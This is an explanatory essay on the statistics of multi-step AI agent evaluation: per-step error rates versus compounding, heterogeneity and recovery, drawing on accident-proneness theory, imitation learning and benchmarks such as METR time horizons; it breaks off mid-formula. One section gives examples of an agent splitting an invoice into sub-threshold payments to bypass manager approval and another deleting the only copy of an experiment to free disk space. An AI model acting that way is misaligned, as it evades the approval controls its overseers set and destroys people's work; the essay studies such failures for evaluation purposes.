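# Separating Per-Step Dispositions from Compounding Effects in Multi-Step Agent Evaluations

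## How a failure in a long run can arise

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files, searching the web, and sending messages. People give agents tasks that take many actions, such as repairing a fault in a program or processing a batch of invoices. Researchers evaluate agents by recording how often they fail at such tasks, but they can't tell from the failure rate alone why an agent failed. If an agent fails at its fortieth action, the cause may be a weakness it already had at the first action, something that went wrong in between, or a task it could never have completed.

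*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into three parts. The *model* takes in text and produces more text and requests for action. The *harness* is the control software around the model. It defines which tools the model may call, checks each request, carries it out and returns the result. The *environment* is whatever the actions can change, such as a file system or database. The model's *context* is the text it receives at a given moment, which contains the instructions, the conversation so far, the results of earlier tool calls and any notes the harness has saved.

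A *step* is one model decision and the resulting action or answer. A *turn* is one exchange between the model and a user or environment, and it may contain several steps. For example, when a user asks for a summary, the agent might open two files, write a third and reply, all in one turn. A *run* is one complete attempt at a task, and the record of a run is its *trajectory*. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,518 trajectories in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. Their runs averaged 28 steps on software repair and 33 on command-line tasks, and the longest reached 200.

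In a long run, the visible failure can come well after its cause. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced faults back through failed runs and found that the median fault arose 18% of the way through the run. In 37 of 88 runs from Who&When, a collection of failed runs, the fault came before the step that human labellers had marked as decisive.

A *per-step disposition* is the probability that a model acts in a certain way at a step, given its context. *Exposure* is the number of steps in a run at which the model could act that way. If a model wrongly deletes a file at one step in a thousand, about 2% of its 20-step runs and about 18% of its 200-step runs will contain at least one such deletion, even though the model is the same in both.

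*History dependence* means that what happened at earlier steps changes the probability of failure at a later step. For example, an agent may misread a column heading at step 3, copy the error into its notes, and go wrong at step 15 because of it. *Heterogeneity* means that tasks, models or runs differ before the first step in ways that make some more likely to fail throughout. For example, some tasks may need a password that the agent lacks.

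### Three agents with the same failure rate

Suppose three agents each attempt a large number of 20-step tasks, and a run ends at its first fatal error.

The first agent has a 2% chance of failing at every step. It gets through all twenty with probability 0.98^20, or about 0.67, so it fails 33% of the time. In a third of its tasks, the second agent meets an obstacle it can never get past, and it never fails at the others. The third agent's risk of failing starts at 0.19% and grows by 0.19 percentage points a step, reaching 3.8% at step 20, because each step leaves behind something, such as an unchecked assumption or an outdated note, that makes the next step riskier. Multiplying its probabilities of getting through each of the twenty steps also gives about 0.67.

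| | Constant 2% risk | A third of tasks impossible | Risk grows 0.19 points a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure over 20 steps | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Failure over 40 steps | 55% | 33% | 80% |
| 20-step forecast from the first step's risk | 33% | 29% | 4% |
| Failure with a clean context after step 10 | 33% | 33% | 19% |
| Failure with one fresh attempt after a failed run | 11% | 33% | 11% |

An evaluator who records only whether runs fail gets the top row and cannot tell the agents apart. Recording when they fail helps somewhat. The *hazard* is the probability of failing at a given point, given no earlier failure. The third agent's hazard rises twentyfold, and a few hundred runs would be enough to detect this. They would not be enough to explain it, since tasks whose last steps are the hardest would produce the same curve. The second agent is harder to distinguish from the first. If its obstacles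 are spread evenly over the twenty positions, its hazard rises only from 1.7% to 2.4%, close to the first agent's constant 2%.

Doubling the length of the run distinguishes the three agents, assuming that longer tasks are no more likely to contain an impossible obstacle and that the third agent's risk keeps rising at the same rate. The first agent has twice as many steps at which it could fail. The third does too, and its risk throughout the second half is higher than at any point in the first.

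Single-step tests are a fair guide only to the first agent, whose results an evaluator can multiply up to the length of a run. For the second agent, the 29% forecast is nearly right as an average but wrong for every individual task, because each task's true figure is either 0% or 100%. The forecast also assumes that obstacles are spread evenly across steps. If they were all at step 12, a test of opening steps would show no risk. The third agent looks almost perfectly safe in single-step tests because a fresh context contains none of the clutter that causes its failures.

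The three agents also need different fixes. Halving the first agent's risk at each step, through better training or by checking every action, lowers its failure rate to 18%. The second agent needs the missing password, a more capable model, or someone to screen out the tasks it cannot do. Taking more care at each step or retrying does not help it. For the third, clearing the context halfway through the run returns the risk to 0.19%, provided that the clutter is only in the context.

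### When no single step is at fault

Some failures don't fit in the table because every step would pass inspection. Suppose a company requires a manager's approval for payments above $10,000, and an agent settles a $36,000 invoice in four payments of $9,000. Each payment is within the agent's authority, but together they bypass the approval requirement. A reviewer who judges the steps one at a time finds a per-step failure rate of zero, however long the run is.

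Rahman and colleagues describe a related case in which an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. Each step was reasonable when viewed locally, and the run passed its test. In about 43% of the runs that failed their task, they also found that the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point. That figure overstates how often acceptable steps add up to harm, because their annotators marked a step as an error only if it was wrong on the evidence available at the time and led away from every path that could still solve the task. A run with no marked error may still contain many small faults.

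Gradual harm can also work through history dependence, and the two are easy to confuse. In the scenarios of Bisconti and colleagues, a simulated user asks for harmless edits to office files and later makes a risky request. An agent fails if a file ends up in an unsafe state, regardless of what the agent wrote in reply. Unlike the split invoice, where no single request is dangerous, these scenarios contain one dangerous request, so the earlier turns matter only if they make the agent more likely to comply with it.

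### Accident-prone workers and contagious accidents

Statisticians met the same ambiguity a century ago in factory accidents. In *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*, Greenwood and Yule (1920) asked why some workers had several accidents while most had none. They described two departures from pure chance and expected both to occur in reality. An accident might change a worker's risk of having another, or workers might differ in risk from the start. One of their data sets covers five weeks of accidents among 648 women who made artillery shells.

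| Accidents per worker | Workers observed | Expected if all share one risk | Expected if risks differ from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 447 | 406 | 442 |
| 1 | 132 | 189 | 140 |
| 2 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 21 | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |

Unequal liability fits far better than equal chance, but it was not compared with an equally developed alternative. Greenwood and Yule also derived formulas for the case in which each accident changes the chance of the next, but found them too laborious for general use.

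In *On a General Class of "Contagious" Distributions*, the mathematician William Feller (1943) treated the distributions of Greenwood and Yule, George Pólya and Jerzy Neyman as members of one family. Pólya's distribution comes from an urn in which every ball drawn adds more balls of its colour, which models true contagion. Later in the 1940s, Feller pointed out in *On the Theory of Stochastic Processes, with Particular Reference to Applications* that Greenwood and Yule had obtained the same distribution without any contagion. A good fit to accident counts is therefore no evidence that one accident makes another more likely. Goal counts in football matches show the same pattern, and either momentum or unequal skill would explain it.

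The algebra behind this is short. Choose the unit of time so that the average worker has one accident per unit. In the contagious version, a worker with *k* accidents by time *t* has the next one at the rate

(1 + *kd*) / (1 + *td*),

where *d* sets the strength of the contagion. Each accident pushes the rate up, and time without accidents lets it fall. In the other version every worker has a fixed rate, and the rates vary across workers along a skewed curve (a gamma distribution) with mean 1 and variance *d*. An insurer who knows only that a worker has had *k* accidents by time *t* will estimate that worker's rate as (1 + *kd*) / (1 + *td*), the same expression. In the first version accidents change the worker; in the second they change only the insurer's estimate. Because the formulas agree for every possible record, a complete diary of every worker's accidents could not separate the two.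 Preventing an accident and watching what follows could.

Most pairs of hypotheses match less closely than this one, and for those pairs individual histories contain information that totals lack. In *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness*, Bates and Neyman (1952) wrote out the assumptions of the proneness model and announced a second part on distinguishing it from a generalised form of Pólya's model. The economist James Heckman credits them with showing that making this distinction requires each individual's event history.

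People who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again, either because unemployment damages their prospects or because they already differed in some lasting way. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, calls the first explanation *true state dependence*, meaning that an otherwise identical person who had not been unemployed would have behaved differently afterwards. He calls the second *spurious state dependence*.

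He illustrates the possibilities with people who each draw red or black balls from their own urn, where red stands for the event. If all urns have the same unchanging mixture, past draws don't predict future ones. If the mixtures differ between people but never change, a record of red draws predicts more red because it is evidence that the person's urn contains more red balls. If all urns start alike and each red draw adds red balls, past red draws predict more red because they cause it. If someone randomly swaps part of each urn's contents between draws, regardless of the last colour drawn, recent draws predict the next few without causing them. Similarly, when an outside web service has problems for an hour, an agent using it makes a cluster of errors, none of which causes another.

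Heckman also warns that an analyst who pools many people and regresses present events on past ones, without allowing each person a separate baseline, will find dependence where none exists. In his data on married women's employment, poor control for differences in the women's baselines greatly exaggerated the estimated effect of past work on present work.

### The same ambiguity in agent data

Rahman and colleagues found that in software engineering, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. They conclude that one wrong step makes the next 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. But the calculation pools steps from different runs, and pooling can produce the same pattern even when no step affects the next. Suppose 8% of runs have a 50% error rate and the other 92% have a 1%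 error rate, with every step independent of the one before. Pooled together, these runs have an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 41% after a wrong one. Real agents' runs are unlikely to divide so neatly into two groups, and some of the measured increase is probably due to earlier errors, but the ratio alone is not enough to determine how much.

Success rates vary widely across tasks and models. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) used a benchmark on which 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each. Of the model-task pairs, 65.0% failed every time, 12.5% succeeded every time and 22.5% had mixed results. If every pair had shared the overall success rate of about 24%, only about 1% would have succeeded all three times.

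Lee also reports a sign of history dependence. Calling a tool outside the set that most successful runs used raised the chance that the next call would also fall outside it by 22.7 percentage points. Part of that increase may arise because some stages of a task invite unusual tools, as with the urns whose contents were randomly swapped. The same confound affects the best-known summaries of agent ability. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that a single curve of success against task length can be compatible with falling, constant or rising risk within tasks, and uses repeated runs as a test.

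### What a disposition is conditional on

Where to draw the line between a disposition and an accumulated effect is partly a choice, because a model's behaviour always depends on its context. While the model's weights stay fixed, the same context gives the same output probabilities at step 2 and at step 200. Earlier steps affect later ones through the text the harness passes on and the state they leave the environment in.

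An agent might make errors at 1% of steps when its context is free of errors and at 5% when the context already contains one. An evaluator who holds the entire context fixed will find two dispositions, neither of which changes during a run. An evaluator who holds only the current subtask fixed and averages over earlier steps will find an error rate that rises during the run, and will call this history dependence. Both describe the same model correctly, and they would disagree only if one of them compared "the disposition" with "the effect of history" without saying what was held constant.

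The choice of what to reset matters in the same way. If an agent deletes a file at step 4 and the evaluator clears the transcript at step 10, the earlier text no longer influences the model, but the file is still missing. If the evaluator instead restores the file and keeps the transcript, the text still influences the model. If the evaluator starts new runs from states saved at step 10, differences that arose in the first nine steps are present before the new runs begin. What counted as history dependence in the original runs therefore counts as heterogeneity in the new ones.

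## Multiplying step success rates as a baseline

To judge whether a long run fails more often than its steps would suggest, an evaluator needs to know how often it would fail if no step affected another. Suppose a task has *n* steps, all of which must go right, and an agent succeeds at each with probability *p*, whatever happened before. It gets through two steps with probability *p* × *p*, through three with *p*³, and through the whole task with probability

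*p*ⁿ.

If the steps differ in difficulty, the answer is the product of their separate success rates, *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ. This is the *independent-step baseline*. Setting *p*ⁿ equal to a chosen success rate *s* and solving for the length gives the longest task the agent can complete that often:

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

| Success per step | Length at which 50% of runs succeed | Length at which 80% succeed |
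|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 steps | 2.1 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps |

When *p* is close to 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles the task length at which the success rate is 50%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) presents this as grounds for optimism, because an improvement from 99% to 99.5% looks negligible on a single-step test but raises that length from 69 steps to 138.

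### LeCun's argument and its assumptions

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used the same formula to argue that language models have no future in their present form. These models are *autoregressive*, meaning that they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the ones before. In slides for a debate at New York University in March 2023, LeCun let *e* be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)", and PPC Land reported that he repeated this view at a seminar in September 2025.

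Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and lists three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be undone. In a 2024 interview that Sawtell-Rickson (2025) discusses in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun conceded that independence is a strong assumption.

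The constant rate is the easiest assumption to give up, because the product of unequal rates replaces it. Independence can go too, if the evaluator measures the right quantity. The probability that every step succeeds always equals the probability that step 1 succeeds, times the probability that step 2 succeeds given that step 1 did, and so on. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) stresses that this identity is exact however the steps depend on each other. The trouble starts when an evaluator replaces these conditional probabilities with each step's overall success rate, which also counts runs that had already gone wrong. Write *R*ₖ for the probability that the first *k* steps all succeed, and *p*ₖ for the overall success rate at step *k*. Then

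*R*ₖ = *p*ₖ*R*ₖ₋₁ + Cov(success at step *k*, success at all earlier steps).

The true rate is higher than the product if successes tend to occur in the same runs, which makes the covariance positive, and lower if they tend to occur in different runs.

Correlation between step failures can lower a run's success rate only to a certain point below the product of the step success rates. If each of 20 steps fails 1% of the time and failures are independent, 82% of runs are flawless. If all the failures fall in the same runs, 99% are flawless. If no two failures share a run, 80% are flawless, which is the minimum because 20 steps with a 1% failure rate can cause failures in at most 20% of runs. So if an agent's steps really do fail 1% of the time in separate tests, but far fewer than 80% of its 20-step runs succeed, correlation can't explain the gap. The steps must fail more often inside the run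 than they did in the tests.

*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) describes how the accuracy of a chain of model calls that works out the tax on a transaction can be above or below the product of the step success rates. Errors that cluster on the same hard cases push accuracy above the product, while scattered errors and errors that arise when one call passes its result to the next push it below.

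The formula also requires a count of steps, and tokens are a poor unit for that count. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong et al., 2025) cites measurements in which only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and argues that the exponent should be the number of consequential choices. With an error rate of 1%, a 1,000-token answer has almost no chance of being correct if every token counts, and a 60% chance if only 50 do. That alone doesn't refute LeCun, because the decline is still exponential, only slower, if consequential tokens remain a fixed share of the text. Arbuzov and colleagues predict a decline gentler than exponential, which requires the number of consequential choices to grow more slowly than the text, or to stop growing.

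Evaluators who assume a per-step success rate instead of measuring it can always choose one that reproduces the overall success rate they observe. *Less Is More* (2026) compares ways of using language models to answer questions about program code. With the model Qwen 72B, a tool-using agent that took 4.8 steps on average matched the right result 25.0% of the time, against 58.3% for another design. The paper suggests compounding errors as a cause, since 90% accuracy per step would give roughly 59% overall. But an overall rate of 25% would require about 75% accuracy per step. The paper calls its hypothesis "structural rather than experimentally isolated".

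### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Researchers in imitation learning, which trains a program to copy an expert's choices, had studied compounding errors well before LeCun's slides. A program that learns to steer a car from an expert's driving sees only the positions that a good driver gets into. After one bad turn, it faces a view of the road that it never saw in training. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a program that errs with probability *ε* in the situations the expert meets may make up to *T*²*ε* mistakes on average over *T* steps. At each step it has a chance *ε* of going off course, after which it may be wrong at every remaining step.

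Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some problems do produce quadratic growth, citing a sequence task in which each prediction takes the previous one as input. Their formula for this task matches a series of yes-or-no outputs in which one mistake makes every later output wrong until a second mistake cancels the first. When *ε* is 2%, the formula gives 3.3 wrong outputs in 20 and 10.3 in 40, whereas independent errors at the same rate would give 0.4 and 0.8.

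This result is compatible with *p*ⁿ because *T*²*ε* limits the number of mistakes, whereas *p*ⁿ is the chance of making none. The program makes its first mistake in a familiar situation, at its usual rate for such situations, and the extra mistakes all come afterwards. If a single mistake ruins the task, the extra ones don't lower the success rate further. They matter when the grader counts mistakes, or when the agent could otherwise have recovered.

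Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), which trains the program on the situations its own actions lead to. The program acts, an expert labels the right action in every situation it reached, and the next version trains on all the examples collected so far. After enough rounds, the expected cost grows as *uTε*, where *u* is the extra cost of one mistake if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an expert could get back on course within a few steps, *u* is a small constant and the growth is linear. Otherwise, *u* may be as large as *T*, which makes the growth quadratic again.

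*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) applies this analysis to language models, which learn from human text but generate from their own output. Perplexity, the usual quality measure, scores a model's predictions on text that people wrote. It correlated almost perfectly with the average error per step (0.9997) but weakly with the accumulated error (0.40). Like single-step tests in a fresh context, perplexity largely misses errors that build on earlier ones.

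Quadratic growth is a worst case, and later theory has narrowed the conditions for it. Foster and colleagues proved in 2024 that the number of demonstrations plain imitation needs can be independent of run length. Their result applies when training uses the logarithmic loss (the standard objective for predicting the next token), the total penalty over a run is bounded, and the program can in principle represent the expert's behaviour. The complexity of what it has to learn must also stay fixed as runs get longer, for example because the same rule applies at every step. The older bound holds *ε* fixed while *T* grows, but a longer demonstration contains more examples, so under these conditions the error per step falls as demonstrations lengthen.

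### Agents that recover

Agents often notice a failed command or a broken test and fix it. Miranda proposes an alternative to (1 − *e*)ⁿ that has two states, on course and off course. Suppose an agent on course has a 2% chance of leaving it at each step, and an agent off course has a 20% chance of returning. In the long run, departures and returns balance. If *x* is the share of steps spent off course, then 0.02 × (1 − *x*) = 0.20 × *x*, and *x* is 0.02 / 0.22, or about 9%.

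An agent that starts on course gets very close to this share within 20 steps. If the grader checks only where the agent ends up, the agent succeeds 91% of the time after either 20 or 200 steps. Multiplying its step success rates gives 67% and 2%, which are correct for the share of runs with no mistakes, but the grader didn't check for mistakes along the way.

Some errors do become permanent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* accounts for these by adding a probability that an error turns into failure before the agent repairs it. If that probability is 2% for each step spent off course, and the other two rates are unchanged, success eventually declines exponentially with length, but by only about 0.17% a step. About 85% of 100-step runs survive, compared with 13% under *p*ⁿ. An exponential curve is therefore weak evidence for LeCun's assumptions, since the fitted rate may be the rate of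 failed repairs. Miranda suggests comparing the two models directly on systems with a hard checker, such as the proof checker Lean, which can reject a bad step and let the model try again.

### Averaging over unequal tasks

Suppose an agent never fails a step on half of its tasks and succeeds at 90% of steps on the other half. If each task takes 20 steps, it completes all of the easy tasks and 12% of the hard ones, so its task success rate is 56%. An evaluator who pools the steps finds an average step success rate of 95% and predicts that the agent will complete 0.95^20, or 36%, of its tasks.

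The prediction is 20 points too low even though the steps within each task are independent here. Runs on hard tasks tend to fail early, so 88% of the runs still free of errors after 19 steps are on easy tasks. Among all the error-free runs, the success rate at step 20 is therefore 98.8%, although the agent has not improved. The early loss of runs on hard tasks also complicates hazards fitted to human task time.

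Averaging over the steps of a single task causes the opposite error. If 19 steps always succeed and one succeeds half the time, the task succeeds half the time, but raising the average step rate of 97.5% to the 20th power gives 60%. The safe order is to multiply within each task, then average over tasks.

Repeated runs show how large the averaging error can be in real data, because separate runs of a task can't influence one another. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models five attempts at each of 467 tasks. The weakest, gpt-5.4-mini, succeeded in 68.5% of its attempts. If all tasks were equally hard for it, it would succeed in all five attempts on 15% of them, but it did so on 42%.

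### Solo subtasks and chains in APIFlow-Bench

The benchmark of Wan and colleagues can also be used to test the independent-step baseline, because it contains the same subtasks alone and in sequence. It has 13 simulated *worlds*, each a set of web services that an agent operates by sending requests. Typical subtasks are renewing an expired access token, correcting a request that a service rejected, or reading every page of a long result. A generator built each subtask on the verified end state of the one before, with up to 20 subtasks per world in eleven of the worlds. In the solo version, an agent attempts one subtask. In the chained version of length *k*, it starts from the world's initial state and receives a single instruction describing the goal of subtask *k*.

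To succeed, an agent must pass two checks. A state check confirms that a distinctive value, available only through the correct requests, reached the agent's workspace. An *answer card* then compares the agent's final answer with the correct one, field by field.

Models passed 92.9% of solo attempts. For the baseline, Wan and colleagues multiplied solo rates estimated separately for each model and world, so that stable differences between models or worlds could not create a gap between observed and predicted rates. For chains of length 2, the pooled observed and predicted rates agreed, at 84.3% and 84.4%, though large discrepancies in individual worlds cancelled out. At length 20, models passed 74.4% of the chains, compared with the 41.4% predicted by the baseline.

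Wan and colleagues offer two explanations for the 33-point gap. One is that the grader checks only the last subtask and the earlier ones it treats as critical dependencies, and the designers kept the links between subtasks sparse. Successful 20-subtask runs took a median of 14 tool calls, less than one per subtask, so the agents were skipping work that was included in the prediction. This effect could be large. A predicted success rate of 41.4% over 20 subtasks corresponds to about 95.7% for each, and at that rate, if failures are independent, a chain of just seven subtasks would succeed 73% of the time.

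The other explanation is correlated competence, meaning that a model that handles a world's early subtasks tends to handle the later ones too. Because the baseline already allows for differences between models and worlds, this correlation would have to arise within runs, for instance when an agent works out how a service reports errors and keeps using what it learned. A rerun that required and checked all 20 subtasks would show how much of the gap each explanation accounts for. The current result shows that the baseline doesn't predict these scores well, but it doesn't show that success on consecutive steps is correlated.

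Most of the failures came from two of the nine worlds, which doesn't look much like a small risk repeated 20 times. Of the 219 failed runs behind the 74.4% figure, 169 passed every state check and failed only the answer card, because the agent reported a wrong value, left out a field or never filled in the card. The two worlds account for 167 of these 169 runs. Models passed 4% of the full chains in one of them and 18% in the other. In the remaining seven worlds they passed about 92%, almost the same as on solo subtasks. Wan and colleagues conclude that a longer chain gives an agent more chances to meet the one subtask or delivery that breaks the run. The split between worlds resembles the pattern for the agent in the earlier comparison, which meets an impassable obstacle in a third of its tasks and never fails at the rest.

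The comparison at length 20 leaves out two of the eleven full-length worlds. Wan and colleagues screened the benchmark for chains that no model passed in any of its 95 attempts, and found 18 among 226. A reference solution passes each of them, but the grader checks intermediate steps that the compressed instruction doesn't mention. Wan and colleagues leave open whether these chains are unfair or merely hard. Removing tasks because every model failed them raises the observed rate, which is 60.9% with both worlds included, but it can't explain the whole gap. Even if the baseline were 100% for the two missing worlds, its average over all eleven would be 52%.

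No model passed one of the solo subtasks. If that subtask belongs to one of the nine remaining worlds, the predicted success rate for that world's full chain is zero, which could explain up to 11 of the 33 points. Nine worlds is also a small sample, so two unusual worlds can shift the average substantially. Even over all eleven worlds, the best model's score of 72.7% has an uncertainty range of 45.5% to 90.9%.

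### A report of faster-than-independent decline

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Beyond pass@1*, that success falls faster than it would if errors were independent. They tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, grouped by how long a person would need. With their standard agent design, average success was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium, 50.5% on long and 52.1% on very long ones.

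The baseline treats a medium task as two short ones and a long task as four. The paper supports its conclusion with two examples, Qwen3 30B on long tasks and Mistral Nemo on medium ones. Applying the same rule to all ten models gives a different overall result (all figures are percentages).

| Model | Short | Medium, predicted | Medium, observed | Long, predicted | Long, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
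| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9 | 86.3 | 92.9 | 74.5 | 84.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9 | 88.2 | 96.0 | 77.7 | 78.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9 | 88.2 | 93.9 | 77.7 | 81.8 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9 | 90.1 | 89.9 | 81.1 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8 | 65.3 | 59.6 | 42.6 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7 | 54.3 | 52.5 | 29.5 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7 | 55.8 | 44.4 | 31.1 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8 | 57.5 | 47.5 | 33.0 | 22.2 |
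| Mistral Nemo | 53.5 | 28.6 | 12.1 | 8.2 | 12.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3 | 6.4 | 9.1 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

On medium tasks, six of the ten models score below the prediction, one of them only slightly. On long tasks, eight of the ten score above it, though several of the differences are within the margin of error. If each very long task counts as eight short ones, all ten models score above the prediction on very long tasks.

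This table also does not reliably show that agents do better than independent errors allow. The prediction is biased downwards because it raises an average over 99 different short tasks to a power. The long tasks are also not sequences of the short ones. Human time is a poor guide to the number of steps. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same human length need 15 to 25. The harness also stopped runs at 50 or 70 steps (the paper gives both figures) or 120,000 input tokens, and these limits are more likely to cut off long tasks.

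Khanal and colleagues attribute the supposed shortfall to positive correlation between errors, meaning that an agent that has made one error tends to make more. But under *p*ⁿ, a run already fails at its first error, so later errors can't lower the success rate. For given step success rates, this kind of correlation concentrates the errors in fewer runs and leaves more runs error-free. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, makes a similar mistake. It suggests that because agents rarely undo an early error, the chance of an error-free run falls faster than a constant hazard would imply, but an agent's ability to undo errors has no bearing on whether it made any.

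Khanal and colleagues also find that a larger share of runs on longer tasks end before the agent has finished even the first subtask. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share rises from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. They take this as evidence of correlated errors, but when a run fails this early, there are few earlier steps whose errors could have caused the failure. The same pattern would appear if longer tasks were harder at the start.

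A steep curve isn't enough either, because constant step rates also produce one when the rates are low. An agent that completes 60% of subtasks will complete 36% of pairs and 13% of sets of four. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built families of tasks that grow by adding subtasks, and found that success drops sharply after the first few additions. Their more informative example is a robot agent that reliably moves a single block but fails completely at three moves in a row. Three rates near 100% cannot multiply to zero, but to learn anything from the failure, an evaluator would have to test the second and third moves separately, from the positions that the earlier moves leave behind.

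Under controlled conditions, success rates do sometimes fall faster than they would if errors were independent. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) had models carry out simple repetitive operations on long sequences. The share of fully correct outputs fell faster than exponentially beyond a certain length, typically between 10 and 300 items, which is far too short to exhaust the models' context. The paper fits the curve with a model in which errors at different positions influence each other. The curve would also bend if accuracy per item fell as the whole sequence got longer. Sinha and colleagues also found that accuracy fell over a run of identical operations, partly because of self-conditioning.

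### Building a fair baseline

A comparison can settle the question only if it tests the same steps separately and as a chain. The evaluator saves a correct state of the environment before each subtask and measures how often the agent completes the subtask from there. The agent then attempts the whole chain with the same tools, instructions that state the same requirements, and limits high enough to allow for the extra work. The product of success rates should exclude any subtask the agent can legitimately skip.

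Grading must also match between the solo test and the chain. If the solo test requires a correct final answer for every subtask, the chain's grader must require all of those answers too, or the evaluator should multiply only the success rates of the subtasks that the chain's grader checks. An agent that is allowed to fix its mistakes in the chain must also be allowed to fix them in the solo test.

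The step success rates should be specific to each model and task, and the evaluator should multiply them before taking any average. Estimating them takes many trials, because small errors grow with the number of steps. Mistaking a step rate of 98% for 99% raises the 20-step forecast from 67% to 82%, and measuring a 98% rate to within half a percentage point (one standard error) takes about 800 attempts. But extra attempts at the same few tasks can't replace a wider range of tasks. Wan and colleagues resampled whole worlds to calculate their uncertainty, and estimate that treating each run as independent would have made their intervals about half as wide as they should be.

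## What success curves and repeated runs reveal about risk over time

Testing each step alone and then in sequence takes many runs, and few benchmarks allow it. To study whether an agent's risk rises or falls during a task, researchers have often compared its success on tasks of different lengths instead. Their data come mainly from METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own.

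METR reports a *time horizon* for each agent. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which a fitted curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and the agent is usually several times faster.

The suite behind the published figures has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores every result. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that this was impossible or gave invalid results for 29% of the tasks, for which METR relies on an expert's value. METR then launches six runs of the agent on each task and fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

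*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

*S*(*t*) is the success rate on tasks that take a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and the slope *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of *t* at which *S*(*t*) is 80%.

METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, at 4 hours and 50 minutes (discussed in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026). The 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. For the next version, Opus 4.6, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the suite has few tasks that long. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

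Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the assessment adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

METR's run data show only the final result of each run, not when a failed run went wrong. Any hazard fitted to these data therefore comes from comparing different tasks.

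### From a constant hazard to a falling one

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest account of METR's curves. Every minute of human work in a task carries the same risk of failure, so the success rate is

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

This is the product formula with human minutes in place of steps, and *h* becomes a half-life, as in radioactive decay. The 50% horizon therefore determines every other horizon. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times as long, or about a third, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

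Ord drew these curves over METR's chart and judged that they fit about as well as the logistic curves, with one fewer parameter. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents rarely recover from mistakes.

Human success rates did not fit a constant hazard. On METR's chart, they were about 50% at an hour and a half and still above 20% at twelve hours. A constant hazard would give 25% at three hours and 0.4% at twelve. Ord's essay gives 6.25% at twelve hours because it halves the success rate at each doubling of length instead of squaring it, so the gap is wider than his figure implies. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the chart may mix people of different abilities. He added in a footnote that tasks of unequal difficulty could have the same effect on an AI agent's curve.

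Hamilton (2026) dropped the assumption of a constant hazard and fitted a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines or patients last:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*κ*).

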